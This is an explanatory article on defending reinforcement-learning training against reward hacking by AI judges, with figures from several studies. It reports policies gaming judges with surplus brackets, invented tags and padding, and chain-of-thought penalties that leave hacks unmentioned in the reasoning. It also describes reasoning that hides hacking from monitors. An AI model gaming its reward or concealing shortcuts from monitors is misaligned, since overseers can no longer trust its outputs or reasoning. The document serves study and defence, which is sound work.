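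*RLAC* (2025), the preprint of the same study, reports that replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones slightly lowered a 4-billion-parameter policy's share of correct facts, from 0.619 before training to 0.607. Freezing the critic raised the share to 0.825, just above the 0.817 reached with a critic that kept learning. But the policy trained with the frozen critic did this by writing less. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the policy trained with the learning critic gave 21.6.

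On programming problems, the critic proposed a test that the program might fail. A frozen critic's tests exposed real errors 42.3% of the time at first and 33.9% after three rounds, as the policy learned to avoid them. When the critic kept learning, the rate stayed above 39%. The final programs scored only slightly higher on a standard benchmark, at 93.3% against 92.1%.

This protection is only as good as the validator. A validator can check a date of birth against Wikipedia, but it has no comparable source for whether a biography is fair to its subject. Checking fairness would require another judge, which the policy could exploit instead.

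### Retraining the scorer on its own mistakes

Researchers can look for a scorer's weaknesses themselves and repair them, instead of adding a critic. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) introduces one such method, REFORM. The reward model steers a language model, as it writes, towards answers that the reward model will score wrongly. The reward model then trains on those answers.

A search like this needs an independent way to tell when a score is wrong, because high-scoring answers include good ones as well as overrated ones. One solution is to start from pairs that people have labelled and look for variants of the worse answer that score well. The search then resembles an editor's work, but it targets the scorer's weak points rather than a chosen type of error.

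REFORM repairs a reward model, which takes little compute to retrain. A judge that works from written instructions would need either new instructions, which hardly helped in Wahi's tests, or fine-tuning like the Meta researchers used. The search can also miss exploits that the policy discovers only after hundreds of steps, so one round of repairs before training may not prevent exploitation later in the run.

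### Penalising drift from the starting model

A policy that stays close to its starting model will probably keep writing the kind of answers on which researchers tested the judge. The usual way to encourage this is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

r − β ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π is the probability that the current policy gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average penalty over answers is β times the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model.

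If training finds the best policy under this reward, each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains an exploit that raises the score by 0.5. With β at 0.05, the odds of the exploit grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and it ends up in 69% of answers. With β at 0.25, the factor is 7.4, and the exploit appears in less than 0.1% of answers.

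But the penalty holds back good answers in the same way. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 10% of the time, and a correct solution scores 0.5 more than a wrong one. With β at 0.05, the policy would learn to solve the problem almost every time. With β at 0.25, it would reach only 45%. A strong penalty protects best against exploits that the starting model almost never produces, and does little to separate good behaviors from bad ones when both are common.

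### Avoiding rewards that depend on exact wording

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different restriction. They argue that exploits are often fragile. A wrong answer may fool the judge only with one particular kind of formatting, while a right answer should keep its reward if the policy words it slightly differently. The policy should therefore prefer regions where small changes to its weights make little difference to the reward. The objective becomes

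J − γ‖∇J‖²

J is the average reward, and ∇J is its gradient, which measures how steeply J changes with the weights. The second term penalises steepness, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm calculates the gradient, changes the weights slightly, and calculates it again on the same answers. This lengthens the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but writing the answers takes 7.4 seconds, so a whole step takes only about 1% longer.

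The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, saw the true answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the policies' accuracy on new problems and, for comparison, results for an exact checking program.

| Protection | 0.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, exact check | 1.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, exact check |
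|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 52.1% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| Drift penalty | 24.2% | 44.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without a drift penalty or gradient regularization, the larger policy's accuracy collapsed to 1.9%, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Policies filled their responses with surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. The drift penalty prevented the collapse, and gradient regularization did better, but neither matched training with the exact check. For the smaller policy, the drift penalty also lowered performance by eight points when the reward was already accurate. The figures for the smaller policy are averages of three runs, but those for the larger one come from single runs.

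The size of the gradient also increased when exploitation began, which served as a warning. Neither this warning nor the protection would work for an exploit that does not depend on exact wording. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even favour such an exploit, though they did not see this happen. Padding answers for a judge that prefers long ones seems a likely example, because almost any padding would earn the extra reward.

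They also tried replacing the drift penalty's reference model, originally the starting model, with the current policy at regular intervals. On summarization, this raised one small model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, but a newer one's fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. The researchers think the resets work by giving training time to settle in a less steep region. All these methods require someone to choose how strong the protection should be. Choosing well takes a trusted measure of quality, which a team relying on a judge usually lacks.

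### Using several judges or stopping early

An ensemble scores each answer with several judges and uses the average or the lowest score. Suppose three judges each accept a certain kind of wrong answer 20% of the time. All three accept it only 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but could still do so 20% of the time if they share a weakness. The eight votes in the debate experiments are not an ensemble, because they all came from one judge.

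Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reported that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Language models used as judges often share weaknesses. For example, the same invented refusal rules fooled both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b. Judges from different developers are probably better than several sizes of one model, but each extra judge adds a model call per answer.

Stopping early takes no extra compute and works against any exploit that takes time to develop, but it is hard to know when to stop. In the CHERRL runs, exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so no fixed number of steps would have suited them all. Teams can save the policy at regular intervals and go back to an earlier copy once a monitoring agent or a human comparison shows a problem. Gao and colleagues found that a drift penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early,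 so using one doesn't remove the need to choose when to stop.

### When training acts on the reasoning

Many policies write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes remarks that they are taking a shortcut. Penalising these remarks seems like an easy way to discourage shortcuts. Google analysed an existing run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on the reasoning.

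Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

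If those features fairly measure the amount of hacking, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. The number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. That pressure may not have caused the extra hacking, since policies often hack more as training goes on.

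Penalising the reasoning may still help for a while. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI in 2025, found that GPT-4o could detect a stronger model's reward hacking in programming tasks by reading its reasoning. Adding such a monitor to the reward produced more capable and better aligned agents as long as optimisation was light. But a team would struggle to tell when the benefit had ended, because the policy would have been trained to satisfy the same monitor the team relies on to detect hacking.

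It is safer for the judge to score only the policy's output and actions, not its private reasoning. A separate monitor can read the reasoning and alert people, provided its verdict never affects the score. In long tool sessions, the judge can still check each step, because commands and their results count as actions. If the user wants the reasoning too, as in a proof, the policy can repeat it in the answer. In the debate experiments, the solver reasoned privately and then wrote a visible solution, which the judge assessed.

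This advice counts against methods like that of Lin and colleagues, who rewarded reasoning for matching the final answer. The match improved, but some of the improvement could come from the policy learning to write reasoning that looks right.

A model's reasoning can be misleading even when it is not scored. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiments of MacDiarmid and colleagues with open models. When training included a drift penalty, the model still learned to hack, but its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This is probably because the penalty covers every word, so the model is penalized less if it keeps its reasoning close to the starting model's and changes only the part that earns the reward.

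### Where people still have to check

People cannot score every answer. The DeepMind team notes in its blog post that an AI agent's attempt at a single task can run to millions of tokens. The team expects people to set the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. For open-ended tasks, people are also still the best check on whether a rising score means better answers, and they have to decide which saved copy of the policy to keep.

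The number of answers they need to read depends on how rare a problem they want to find. If an exploit appears in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing at least one in n random answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of answers with the exploit | Answers to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Reading about sixty random answers is therefore enough to catch an exploit that has begun to spread, if the readers recognise it. For most teams, reading enough answers to catch an exploit that appears in 0.1% of them is impractical.

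Reviewers can find more exploits with the same amount of reading if they focus on answers likely to contain them, such as those with the highest scores, those on which two judges disagree, and those to types of prompt where the score has risen fastest. The estimate of how common exploits are must then account for the uneven sampling. Suppose a policy has written 10,000 recent answers, and reviewers read 100 of the 1,000 with the highest scores and 100 of the other 9,000. They find an exploit in 30 of the first group and 2 of the second. The estimated share overall is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2%, or 4.8%. Dividing 32 by 200 would give 16%, which is too high because the top answers are half the sample but only a tenth of all answers. Some of the sample should always be random, since exploits may also appear where reviewers don't expect them.

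Reviewers should not see the judge's score or know how far into training the answer was produced, because either could sway them. They also need enough time and, where possible, a reference answer. Kenton and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback can also produce answers that are convincing but wrong, so reviewers who read quickly may miss the same faults the judge missed. Careful reading is slow, and at the fifty minutes per program that McAleese and colleagues recorded, 200 programs would take 167 hours.

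Teams should collect the first sample for human labeling early in training and more at regular intervals, because a check at the end comes too late. In Haosen Wang's runs, exploitation was well advanced within 50 steps. Teams should keep the human labels out of the reward. If they use them to repair the judge, they need a fresh set to test whether the repair worked.
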